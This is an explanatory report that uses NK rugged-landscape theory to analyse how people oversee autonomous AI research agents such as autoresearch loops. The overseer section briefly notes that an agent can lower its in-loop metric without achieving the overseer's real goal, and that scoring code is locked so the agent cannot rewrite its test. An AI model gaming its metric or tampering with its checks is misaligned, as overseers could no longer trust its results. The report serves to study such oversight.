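# Using rugged-landscape search theory to oversee autonomous research agents

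## Research as search and the NK model

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that does empirical research in a loop. It proposes a change, runs it, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. An agent may repeat this research loop hundreds of times before a person looks at the outcome. The overseer, the person responsible for the run, decides which problem to give the agent, how bold its attempts should be, and when to step in.

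Organization theory, the study of how firms and other organizations learn and change, has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. A firm looking for a better way of working can see only the few arrangements close to its present one, and it learns how good they are mainly by trying them. Theorists study this kind of search with the NK model, a family of artificial landscapes in which height stands for quality and the searcher tries to climb. The resemblance to a research agent is close, but few researchers have tested it directly. Most of the evidence on rugged landscapes comes from computer simulations and experiments with people, so applying it to AI agents requires an inference each time.

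### A research loop at work

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, released a small program called Autoresearch. It is an especially clear example of research as search. The program sets a coding agent to work on the script that trains a small language model. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a person writes the instructions in one file, the agent edits only the training script, and a third file, which holds the data preparation and scoring code, stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable.

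In each turn of the loop, the agent edits the script, perhaps by swapping the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the model's weights during training) or changing the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment). The script then trains a fresh model for exactly five minutes, whatever the edit. Next, the fixed code measures validation loss, which is how badly the new model predicts text outside its training data. Autoresearch expresses this loss in bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so quite different architectures can be compared fairly, as the website Garry's List pointed out. If the loss fell, the agent saves the edited script as its new starting point; otherwise, it restores the previous version.

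That last step is the acceptance rule, the test a result must pass before the agent builds on it. The validation loss is the in-loop metric, the score the agent sees and optimises during the run. For an overseer, a held-out evaluation is a test of the same goal on data or measures that the agent does not optimise. The validation loss cannot serve as one, because the agent repeatedly chooses its edits by their score on the validation text. Machine learning practitioners would call that text "held out" in a different sense, because the model never trains on it.

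The online notes *Autoresearch* include a chart of one run in which 83 experiments lowered the loss from about 0.999 to about 0.976 bits per byte. In a longer run, described by Kahn in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, so roughly 97% of its attempts did not help. (At five minutes each, 700 full experiments would take nearly two and a half days, so one of these figures is imprecise.) Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. According to the notes, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This result is better evidence than the falling loss that the agent had found real improvements, because the agent had not experimented on the larger model.

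The finds were modest in kind, since they were repairs to a design that already worked. The notes list gaps in the regularization of the model's attention mechanism, poorly chosen initial weights and overly cautious training schedules.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to tune models automatically. Kahn explained that AutoML systems tend to choose what to try through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent can first read research papers and form a hypothesis. This difference matters because the searcher in the classic landscape models has no information about an option until it tries it, while a language model starts with considerable prior knowledge of which options tend to work. That knowledge should help the agent pick better attempts, but it may also lead the agent to keep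 returning to familiar ones, and the landscape models don't show which effect is larger.

Research loops now do more than tuning. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents at Anthropic that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open AI alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. The team built the agents because it had far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

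OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is the fullest record of how much research people now delegate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates differed greatly by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could reflect a better choice of tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour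 workdays per researcher per day, and that on a typical day over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak use.

Most of this work is probably not an unattended research loop like autoresearch. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), an earlier report from September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

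### From fitness peaks to the NK model

The idea of search as a climb comes from genetics. In 1932 Sewall Wright addressed the International Congress of Genetics and, according to the Santa Fe Institute Press text *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, wanted to explain in plain terms a mathematical theory he had published the year before. He pictured the possible combinations of genes as terrain, with well-adapted combinations as peaks and poorly adapted ones as the valleys between them. Natural selection pushes a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low peak when a higher one lies across the valley. Wright thought populations could escape by dividing into small, partly isolated groups. According to a summary of his theory in Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, chance has an outsized influence in such groups, so they drift apart, and one that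 happens on a better combination can then spread and take over.

Wright's picture of a landscape had no parameter for making the terrain smoother or rougher. Stuart Kauffman added one in the NK model. He published an early version with Simon Levin in 1987, which covered only the smoothest and the roughest landscapes, and the present form with Edward Weinberger in 1989, in a paper on how the immune response matures.

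The model has two numbers. N is how many choices make up a solution. Each choice has two settings, 0 or 1, so there are 2^N solutions, and two solutions are neighbours if they differ in exactly one choice. K is how many other choices each choice depends on. The height of a solution x is the average of N contributions, one for each choice:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i \text{ and its } K \text{ partners})$$

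The modeller builds a landscape by drawing the contributions at random. *Adaptive workforce exploration in complex productivity landscapes* (Granha, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model to study how firms divide labour. In that version, each choice has K randomly chosen partners, and each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1. There is one number for every combination of a choice's own setting and its partners' settings, or 2^(K+1) numbers per choice. The modeller draws these numbers once, and the landscape then stays fixed.

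K determines how much of a solution's value changes when a searcher flips a single choice. The flip gives a new, unrelated value to that choice's contribution and to the contribution of every other choice that has it as a partner. There are K such choices on average, so a flip replaces about K + 1 of the N contributions. When K is small, most of the solution's value survives and its neighbours have similar heights, but little survives when K is large.

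At K = 0 there is exactly one peak. Each choice has a better and a worse setting, regardless of how the others are set. Any solution short of the best has at least one choice on its worse setting, and flipping that choice raises the average without changing the other choices' contributions. So no inferior solution can be a peak, and a searcher who accepts only improvements reaches the best solution in at most N accepted steps.

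At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every choice depends on every other. A single flip replaces all N contributions, and a solution's height carries no information about its neighbours' heights. Take any solution together with its N neighbours. That makes N + 1 independent random heights from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the solution is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). With 2^N solutions in all, the expected number of peaks is

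$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}.$$

For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93, and for N = 20 it is close to 50,000. Between the two extremes, the number of peaks rises with K. Ruggedness refers to the number of separate peaks in a landscape and how weakly a solution's height predicts its neighbours' heights.

Exhaustive search is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no choices give 1,048,576 solutions, and testing them one after another at autoresearch's five minutes each would take about ten years. Testing only the 20 neighbours of the current solution takes an hour and forty minutes. Weinberger showed in 1996 that finding the highest peak is an NP-complete problem, a type for which no fast general method is known. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that when K exceeds 1, even a local peak can be hard to find in the worst cases.

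Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) introduced the model to organization theory. He replaced genes with the attributes that make up an organization's form and assumed that each attribute's effect on performance depends on others. Because such a landscape has several peaks, he argued, an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect, since the starting position influences which peak it discovers. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) note that local adaptation therefore leads searchers to the nearest local peak, which may be very far from the best solution. By 2018 management scholars had published more than 70 papers that built NK models.

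The NK model assigns the effects of choices at random, but the effect of a learning rate in a real experiment is not random. A real research problem also has no known N, since an agent can always think of a new kind of change. The heights in the model are exact, whereas two training runs of the same script can give slightly different scores. The model therefore cannot predict how many peaks a given research problem has, but it is useful for working out how a search rule that does well when choices are independent can fail when they interact.

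### A landscape with three choices

A landscape small enough to write out in full shows the failure. Suppose a training script has three open choices, so that three binary digits describe each version of it. The first digit is 1 if the script uses a new optimizer, the second if it uses a larger batch, and the third if it has a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the weights change slowly. The scores are made up, and higher is better.

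| Solution | Score | Scores after one change | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.42 | 100: 0.38; 010: 0.55; 001: 0.50 | to 010 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 101: 0.61; 011: 0.48; 000: 0.42 | to 101 |
| 010 | 0.55 | 110: 0.36; 000: 0.42; 011: 0.48 | none (local peak) |
| 011 | 0.48 | 111: 0.83; 001: 0.50; 010: 0.55 | to 111 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 000: 0.42; 110: 0.36; 101: 0.61 | to 101 |
| 101 | 0.61 | 001: 0.50; 111: 0.83; 100: 0.38 | to 111 |
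| 110 | 0.36 | 010: 0.55; 100: 0.38; 111: 0.83 | to 111 |
| 111 | 0.83 | 011: 0.48; 101: 0.61; 110: 0.36 | none (highest peak) |

Each score is the average of three contributions. For example, the 0.42 for 000 could come from draws of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.46. No landscape with K below 2 could produce these eight scores, so each choice's contribution here depends on the other two choices. For N = 3 and K = 2, the formula gives an average of 8/4 = 2 peaks, and this landscape has two.

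If a searcher at 000 tests all three single changes and takes the best one, the larger batch, the search moves to 010, which scores 0.55. It ends there because the new optimizer would lower the score to 0.36, the longer warm-up to 0.48, and a return to the smaller batch to 0.42. This makes 010 a local peak, a solution that no single change improves.

If the searcher had adopted the longer warm-up first (001), the score would have risen only to 0.50. Adding the new optimizer (101) would then have raised it to 0.61, and adding the larger batch (111) would have raised it to 0.83, the best score on the landscape. Every step on this path raises the score, so the searcher only has to accept a smaller gain at the start.

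The new optimizer causes the trouble because it helps only with the longer warm-up. Without that warm-up, it lowers the score by 0.04 with the small batch and 0.19 with the large one. With the warm-up, it raises the score by 0.11 and 0.35 respectively. A searcher at 010 who tries the optimizer and the warm-up separately will discard both, because each lowers the score on its own, even though adopting them together would raise it by 0.28.

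The basin of a peak is the set of starting points from which step-by-step improvement ends at that peak. If the searcher always takes the best single change, the basin of 010 contains only 000 and 010, and the other six solutions lead to 111. Most starting points would therefore have led to the better peak, but the unmodified script is one of the two that don't.

Autoresearch keeps the first edit that lowers the loss instead of testing every neighbour before moving. The outcome from 000 therefore depends on the order of the attempts. The search ends at 0.55 if it tries the larger batch before the warm-up, but reaches 0.83 if it tries the warm-up first. If the order is random, the two outcomes are equally likely. A language model does not propose edits in random order, and the example cannot show whether the model's ordering makes the better outcome more or less likely.

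### Near and far, new and known

Both paths through the example are local search, which means trying solutions that differ from the current one in one or a few choices. Distant search means trying solutions that differ in many choices at once, which here means two or three, since there are only three choices. Four solutions are more than one change away from 010, and two of them, 101 and 111, score higher than 0.55. So a distant attempt can help a searcher who is stuck. But it keeps little of what made the current solution good, and if the score falls, the searcher cannot tell which change caused the drop.

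A second pair of terms, exploration and exploitation, comes from March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March uses exploration to cover search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play and discovery, and exploitation to cover refinement, choice, efficiency, selection and execution. In a research loop, exploration means trying uncertain new options, and exploitation means refining and using known ones.

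The two pairs overlap but are not the same. Distance is the number of choices changed, while exploration depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Copying a complete, well-tested recipe from a published paper may change a dozen choices and still be exploitation. On a very rugged landscape, the outcome of changing even one choice is uncertain. On most problems, though, nearby options are also better understood, and many authors don't distinguish between the terms.

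March warned that an organization that only explores puts resources into experiments without getting much benefit from them, and ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little competence in any of them. One that only exploits is likely to settle into a stable arrangement that is worse than others it could have had. March thought the second danger more likely, because the returns from exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner, and are easier to trace to their cause. A learner who follows the feedback will therefore drift toward exploitation. Practice strengthens the drift, because getting better at an activity raises its returns, which is a reason to do more of it. An organization can become so good at an inferior activity that a superior one, at which it is still a beginner, looks worse.

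March wrote about organizations, so applying his argument to agents is an inference, but it fits the autoresearch rule rather well. Each edit has five minutes to outperform a script that already includes every earlier improvement. A new architecture that needs its own learning rate and schedule to perform well will lose that comparison on the first try, and the agent will discard it unless the instructions allow a second attempt.

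### The overseer's problem

The overseer could in principle make up for the loop's limits by recognising that two rejected changes belong together, or by asking for an attempt far from the current solution. The Rundown AI noted that the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' research judgment. This is an argument for keeping human judgment somewhere in the run, though it is difficult to decide where.

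The average OpenAI researcher is responsible for 5.7 agent workdays, or about 46 hours of agent activity, each day. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of that activity. Autoresearch runs five-minute experiments and produces nearly a hundred results in a night, almost all of them failures. If a run has to wait for approval after each experiment, it can go only as fast as a person can approve them.

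A review can also send the search the wrong way. In the three-choice run, an overseer who checks the first round of tests sees a score of 0.55 for the larger batch and 0.50 for the longer warm-up. If she approves the larger batch, as almost anyone would, no single change can then raise the score above 0.55. Without the review, an agent that tried changes in random order and kept the first improvement would have had an even chance of reaching 0.83. An overseer who knew that the new optimizer needs a longer warm-up would have approved that change instead, and done better than both the first overseer and the unreviewed agent. A review therefore helps to the extent that the reviewer knows something the scores don't show. A reviewer who just approves the highest score is following a rule the agent could apply faster itself.

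Leaving the run alone is also risky, because the agent may spend its whole budget refining a poor idea, and this will not be obvious from the record of the run. If the search is stuck at 010, the overseer sees a good early gain followed by a string of failed attempts. She would see the same record if 0.55 were the best possible score.

The agent may also improve the score without achieving what the overseer wanted. The *Autoresearch* notes give an example that involves no tampering. Every run lasts five minutes, so an edit that makes the script process text faster lets the model see more of it and lowers the loss, even if the model learns no better from each passage. That is a real gain if the overseer wants cheaper training, but it may be worth nothing if she wants a better model design for a much longer run. Within the loop, both kinds of improvement appear only as a lower loss. The notes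 recommend locking the scoring code away from the agent, which autoresearch does, and checking that improvements carry over to a larger model. The lock prevents the agent from rewriting the test, but only the second check could expose an edit that passes the test for the wrong reason, and somebody has to decide how often to stop and run it.

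## Judging how rugged a research problem is

How boldly an agent should search and how often a person should check on it depend on how rugged the problem is, because an agent taking small steps can do well on a smooth landscape but get stuck on a rugged one. An overseer can estimate how much a solution's score reveals about the scores of nearby solutions, even though nobody can count the peaks of a real research problem. The NK model provides a scale for interpreting that estimate.

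### The correlation between neighbours

In the model, a solution's height is the average of N contributions, and flipping one choice redraws about K + 1 of them. Suppose each contribution has variance σ². The draws are independent, so the height has variance σ²/N. Two neighbours have N − K − 1 contributions in common, and their heights vary together only through these, which gives a covariance of (N − K − 1)σ²/N². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

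$$\rho = \frac{(N-K-1)\,\sigma^2/N^2}{\sigma^2/N} = 1-\frac{K+1}{N}$$

With N = 20, the correlation is 0.9 for K = 1, 0.5 for K = 9 and 0 for K = 19. This correlation is also the average share of a solution's advantage that remains after one random change. If a solution is 0.10 above the average height, its neighbours are about 0.09 above the average at K = 1 and 0.05 at K = 9. At K = 19 they are no better than solutions chosen at random.

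Bolder changes lose more. A contribution keeps its value only if the searcher flips neither its own choice nor any of its K partners, so the correlation across several changes is the chance that random flips miss all K + 1 of them. For N = 20:

| K | One change | Two changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 9, an attempt that changes five choices at once might as well start from scratch.

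The correlation measures how informative a score is, not how often a search succeeds. The three-choice landscape of the previous section has N = 3 and K = 2, so the formula gives zero, and the twelve neighbouring pairs in its table have a correlation of about −0.08. Yet a searcher who always took the best single change reached the highest peak from six of the eight solutions. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of landscape theory in biology, concludes that ruggedness by itself is generally a poor predictor of whether a climber can reach the high peaks. It cites a very rugged landscape, measured for a metabolic enzyme, in which uphill paths lead to all the high peaks from essentially the same, very large set of starting points.

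### Three tests on a real problem

An overseer can make three fairly cheap measurements before settling on a search policy. They are inferences from the model, not validated instruments.

The most direct way to judge ruggedness is to measure how well a script's score predicts the scores of small variants. An overseer can make one random change to each of 40 varied scripts, run all 80 versions, and correlate the scores within pairs. At autoresearch's five minutes per experiment, this takes six hours and forty minutes. Forty pairs give only a rough estimate. A measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.7, and a measured 0.9 with one between about 0.82 and 0.95. That is enough to distinguish K = 1 from K = 9, but not much more.

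Noise in the scores lowers the measured correlation between neighbouring scripts, so the overseer should also run some scripts twice with different random seeds. If the scores from two runs of the same script correlate at only 0.8, neighbours can correlate at 0.8 at most, and she should divide their measured correlation by 0.8 to correct for the noise. The agent's own log is a poor substitute for random pairs because the agent picks changes it expects to help, and late in a run nearly all its scripts score about the same, which lowers the correlation even on a smooth landscape.

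Another test is to start several independent runs from the same script, let each continue until it stops improving, and compare their final scores. If the scores differ by more than they would from rerunning a single script, the runs have stopped in different places. In the three-choice example, where random-order runs from 000 split evenly between the two peaks, four runs would all reach the same peak only one time in eight. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement when the same language model drives every run, because the runs may all overlook the same options.

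It helps to compare the final scripts as well as the scores. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes computer simulations in which the highest peaks of an NK landscape lie close together when K is small. If runs end with mostly the same settings, that is therefore a sign of few interactions between settings, even if the scores differ a little.

The remaining test is whether two separate improvements still help when combined. It needs four scores: the starting script, the script with each change alone, and the script with both. From 000, the larger batch raises the score by 0.13 and the longer warm-up by 0.08. Together they would add 0.21 if they didn't interact, but they add only 0.06, and each lowers the score once the other is in place. Geneticists call this kind of clash reciprocal sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues report a 2011 proof that a landscape without ties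 between neighbours can have several peaks only if it contains at least one such clash. A landscape with a single peak can also contain a clash if a third change offers a way round it. So an overseer who tests many pairs and finds no clash has some evidence for a single peak, while finding one clash shows only that several peaks are possible.

The improvements have to come from separate runs, or at least from separate trials on the same starting script. Karpathy's 20 accepted changes would not be suitable, because the agent tested each one on top of the earlier ones and discarded changes that conflicted with those.

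With a few more runs, an overseer can test every combination of the changes in a bundle. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which biologists took five mutations in a bacterial gene that together gave strong resistance to an antibiotic, and built all 32 combinations of them. The five mutations can be added one at a time in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Testing every combination of five changes to a training run would also take 32 runs, which at five minutes each is less than three hours.

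### What measurements have found

The best-measured landscapes in machine learning are those of hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training, such as the learning rate. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos (2022) varied one hyperparameter at a time around the best known configuration and found a single peak in 44 of 45 cases (counting low loss as high ground). The remaining case showed an extra peak only because the benchmark recorded several training runs that exceeded a time limit as total failures. That peak vanished when Pushak and Hoos repeated the measurement on a finer grid.

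They also tested whether a single-peaked surface could fit each whole landscape within the error bars of its scores, and could rule this out for only two of the seven. In those two, 3 and 41 configurations out of 62,208 lay on separate, mostly shallow peaks. When they tuned each hyperparameter once, in random order, as if none interacted, the resulting configuration was statistically tied with the best one on every landscape.

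On several of these landscapes, the correlation between a configuration's loss and its distance from the best configuration was near zero. That normally indicates a hard search, the opposite of what the previous statistic suggested, so an overseer shouldn't rely on one statistic alone.

*On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) later mapped about 1,500 landscapes from more than 11 million configurations. Most were fairly smooth and close to single-peaked. Some had dozens of local peaks, but these had small basins, and the landscape flattened near the top, so an agent there sees very little difference between one change and the next.

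Choosing a network's architecture, meaning which components it has and how they connect, looks harder than tuning hyperparameters. Huang and Li found considerably more local peaks on standard architecture-search benchmarks than on hyperparameter landscapes, and expect that methods built for tuning hyperparameters may not transfer. Colin White and colleagues found in 2021 that simple hill-climbing still did well on such benchmarks, and best when they reduced the noise in the scores. Both findings can hold, since a searcher can do well among many peaks if most of them are high. Neither study covers large language models. Pushak and Hoos studied few settings with unordered options, such as a choice between two components, and doubted that their results would extend to most problems with many such settings.

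Huang and Li also give some support for estimating ruggedness with low-compute runs. When they trained on a tenth of the data, the ranking of configurations usually stayed close to the ranking from the full data, with a median correlation above 0.85, and the best tenth of configurations overlapped by more than 60%. In some cases, though, the landscape from the reduced data looked quite different.

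*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) is the largest record of AI agents searching such a space. Two agents, running on the older models Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Each experiment combined a backbone (a pretrained network that turns frames into features), an encoder that processes those features over time, and training settings. The categorical and discrete choices alone allowed 108,000 combinations.

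Li found that architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores across 838 usable runs, which were spread very unevenly over 12 pairings of backbone and encoder. When Li drew ten runs from each of 11 pairings, the share fell to 50%. Most of the effect came from the backbone. Among runs that used the winning backbone, a video model called V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance.

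The share of variance that a choice explains shows how much that choice matters, but not how rugged the landscape is. A landscape with K = 0, where nothing interacts, could also yield 94% if one choice had a much larger effect than the rest. Li's results on a second collision-detection task are more informative because they separate the effects. The backbone explained 33% of the variance, the encoder 16%, and the interaction between them 27%. The best encoder therefore depended considerably on the backbone, although this analysis rests on only 31 experiments with randomly drawn configurations. A different backbone performed best on the second task, so an answer from one problem may not hold for another.

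On the original task, the agents' best score after 50 experiments was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. (Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, so the two sets of scores can't be directly comparable.) The top random configurations all used V-JEPA 2. When a single choice dominates, even random sampling finds it fairly soon. But the agents spent their first ten days on backbones trained only on still images, so an overseer who measured ruggedness from that part of the log would have measured a region that didn't contain the best solutions.

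Bugs silently spoiled about 8,975 of the experiments. One caused the system to score 8,730 of them on contaminated test data, and others made it ignore the chosen loss function or feature-pooling method. The agents repaired most crashes themselves, but people had to find the bugs that produced no error message. Ignored settings are especially misleading when measuring ruggedness, because two scripts that differ only in an ignored setting get the same score apart from noise, which makes the landscape appear smooth. Before trusting a high correlation, an overseer should change something that must affect the score and check that the score changes.

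In 2001, Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for the effects of interdependence outside machine learning, in US patents. They estimated how interdependent an invention's components were from how readily the same kinds of component had combined in earlier patents, and they measured usefulness by later citations. Inventions that combined highly interdependent components tended to receive fewer citations, as expected from the NK model. Citations are a rough measure of usefulness, and the study observed inventors without assigning them problems, so it supports the general idea more than any particular value of K.

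### How long a climb can take

Even an overseer who knew K exactly could not predict how long the search will take. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) reports that Weinberger proved the best NK solution is hard to find when K is 3 or more, and later work extended the proof to K = 2.

The same paper explains why even a local peak can be hard to reach. Some landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so a searcher who starts there and accepts only improvements won't reach a peak in a practical amount of time. Allowing jumps doesn't solve the problem in general because, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method finds a local peak on all such landscapes.

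Kaznatcheev added in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) that a climb can be infeasibly long even on a landscape with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. A research problem could therefore pass the combination test and still take too long to solve by local search. In one of his examples, the landscape has just 120 choices, but a climber who made one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Srivastava and colleagues, who quote this example, caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common, or occur in nature at all.

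These are proofs about worst cases, and local search often works well in practice. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, offers one explanation. Suppose all interactions run through k hub choices, so that the other n − k choices interact with the hubs but not with one another. A searcher who always takes the best single change then reaches a local peak in at most

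$$2^{2k}(n-k+1)$$

steps. With 20 choices and two hubs that is 304 steps, on a landscape of about a million solutions. With ten hubs the bound is larger than the number of solutions, and the guarantee is worthless.

The pattern of interactions thus matters more than their number. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints to Understand the Complexity* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that if choices interact in pairs and the interactions form a tree, with no loops, the length of every uphill path is at most quadratic in the number of choices. A slightly more complex pattern allows exponentially long paths even when no choice interacts with more than three others.

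Once an overseer fixes the hubs, the remaining choices no longer interact, just as at K = 0. With two hubs, she could run four searches, one for each combination of their settings, and each would need at most 18 accepted changes. In real problems, the remaining choices usually still interact somewhat, but Li's backbone looks like a possible hub. The combination test can also help identify hubs, because a choice that keeps appearing in the pairs that clash is probably one.

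### Where the analogy breaks down

Kaznatcheev objected in his 2013 paper that neither data nor theory justified the random distributions that NK modellers choose. Research problems have more order than those distributions assume. For example, learning rates have a sensible middle range, and papers record which components work well together. The hyperparameter measurements suggest that a modeller who picked a moderate K for a tuning problem would overestimate the number of traps.

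Agents can also enlarge the search space, as Li's did when they proposed feeding three backbones into one model, an option absent from the original design. They can also change what counts as a neighbour. In the three-choice example, an agent that treats the new optimizer and the longer warm-up as a single edit can step directly from 010 to 111, which removes the trap. Pushak and Hoos note that the properties of any search landscape depend on how neighbours are defined, and criticise an earlier paper for reporting separate local optima that may have been directly connected under its own definition. A measured correlation therefore depends on both the problem and the kind of edits used, so the overseer should measure it with the kind of edits the agent actually makes.

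A more serious problem is that the score may be wrong. In the NK model, height is quality by definition, but a research agent climbs the in-loop metric, which may not match quality. Huang and Li compared performance on training data with performance on test data and found that the two landscapes had similar shapes and mostly similar rankings, but matched much less well among the best configurations. For XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, the median overlap between the best tenth of configurations on training data and the best tenth on test data was 7%. All three ruggedness tests could give good results on such a landscape, so at least some of the runs also need a held-out evaluation.

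The usual defence of the model is that it lets users change one thing, such as the amount of interaction, and see which search policy copes better when everything else stays the same. The model doesn't have to resemble any particular problem for this, and no laboratory could run the same comparison with real research. Granha and colleagues, for instance, reduce an organisation to two tasks to isolate how demand, skills and interdependence affect the division of labour. The model also works as a calibration standard, because the modeller knows how rugged each landscape is. Huang and Li tested their method for drawing landscapes on NK landscapes before relying on it to draw real ones.

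This defence works as long as the ranking of policies doesn't depend on features peculiar to the model, but sometimes it might. In the NK model with a small, fixed K, uphill paths between distant solutions become vanishingly rare as N grows. In another standard model, Rough Mount Fuji, each solution's height combines random noise with a steady slope towards one solution, and even a slight slope makes that solution reachable with high probability. Srivastava and colleagues use this contrast to argue that the number of peaks is a poor guide to how far a climber can get. A policy of long, patient climbing should look better on a Rough Mount Fuji landscape than on an NK landscape. An overseer who compares policies by simulation should run them on both, and if the ranking changes, a small trial on the real problem is more reliable than either simulation.

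## Setting the brief, tools and starting points

Before a run begins, the overseer writes a brief, which sets out what the agent should pursue and what it may change. She also chooses the agent's tools and starting solution. These decisions determine which solutions the agent can reach, what counts as a small step, and which basin the search begins in.

The three-choice training script shows how much the brief and the starting point can matter. If the brief forbids changes to the warm-up, only four of the eight solutions remain, and the best of them is 010 at 0.55. If the brief allows those changes and the agent starts from 001, which already has the longer warm-up, an agent that keeps any improvement will reach 0.83 whatever order it tries things in. Starting from 000, it had an even chance of reaching 0.83.

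Real agents also tend to stay near their early ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent agents on the same research task and found that they settled into five clusters of similar solutions, or "idea basins", and remained there. An overseer who launches a single run may therefore be leaving the choice of basin to chance.

### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a brief and its revisions steer a long run. Safdar and Saadeldin had one agent design a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network. Such networks normally use attention, a mechanism for relating parts of the input to one another, to compare positions in an image. This agent could apply attention only between channels, the features that the network computes across the image. Most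 published recipes assume the usual arrangement, so the agent's default choices were likely to be partly wrong.

The research loop resembled autoresearch, with validation accuracy as the in-loop metric. The agent also had to change one thing at a time and record its reason in a log, which it read before each proposal. Over about ten weeks it tested roughly 100 hypotheses, using about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The median substantial training run took about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

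On CIFAR-10, a small image-classification benchmark with ten classes, accuracy rose 26.92 points, from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first hypothesis produced 21.41 of those points (79.5%) by adding a feedforward layer, a standard transformer component, to the attention blocks. The log classifies this as a change of settings, which suggests that the starting code already contained the option, switched off. With the layer on from the beginning, the agent would have started at 91.08% and gained 5.5 points. The large first gain therefore reflects a weak starting point at least as much as the agent's ability.

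Accuracy reached 94.11% after 13 hypotheses, and then progress slowed. Nearly all of the next 29 hypotheses adjusted settings, and the agent accepted only six, which together added 0.99 points. The researchers then gave it access to papers and code repositories, allowed code-level changes, and required it to cite a source for each hypothesis or state that the idea was its own extrapolation. It accepted eight of the next 21 hypotheses, for a combined gain of 1.49 points.

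The agent recovered from the plateau because its experiments succeeded more often, which roughly doubled the gain per experiment. The average gain from an accepted change rose only slightly, from 0.17 points during the plateau to 0.19 afterwards. The agent also proposed more changes to code, which made up 5% of its first 42 hypotheses and 76% of those after the intervention.

The researchers made nine interventions in all:

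| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Start | Issued the brief, with the question, constraints, budgets and workflow |
| During the first CIFAR-10 phase | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking the queue |
| After 42 hypotheses | Opened literature access, allowed code-level changes and required a source for each idea |
| Move to CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | Raised the limit on model size and told the agent to re-tune its training settings |
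| During the CIFAR-100 phase | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During the CIFAR-100 phase | Required a full reading of the log each session and introduced a summary written by the agent |
| Before ImageNet-1K, a much larger benchmark | Required bold structural ideas and a novelty check, and listed five example directions |
| Start of the ImageNet phase | Changed the benchmark and set separate screening and validation tests |
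| After 18 ImageNet hypotheses | Stopped the programme |

The agent chose every experiment, but people supplied the major changes of direction. The table does not include the one to two hours a day they also spent watching for breakdowns during active phases.

An agent that inherits a good solution may also inherit settings that don't suit the new task. On CIFAR-10, the agent gained 0.68 points by turning off two methods that blend training images, but on CIFAR-100 it gained 0.77 points by turning one of them back on at a mild setting. It had carried the old choice over and re-tested it only after the instruction to re-tune. Safdar and Saadeldin caution that differences between their test protocols may explain some of these reversals.

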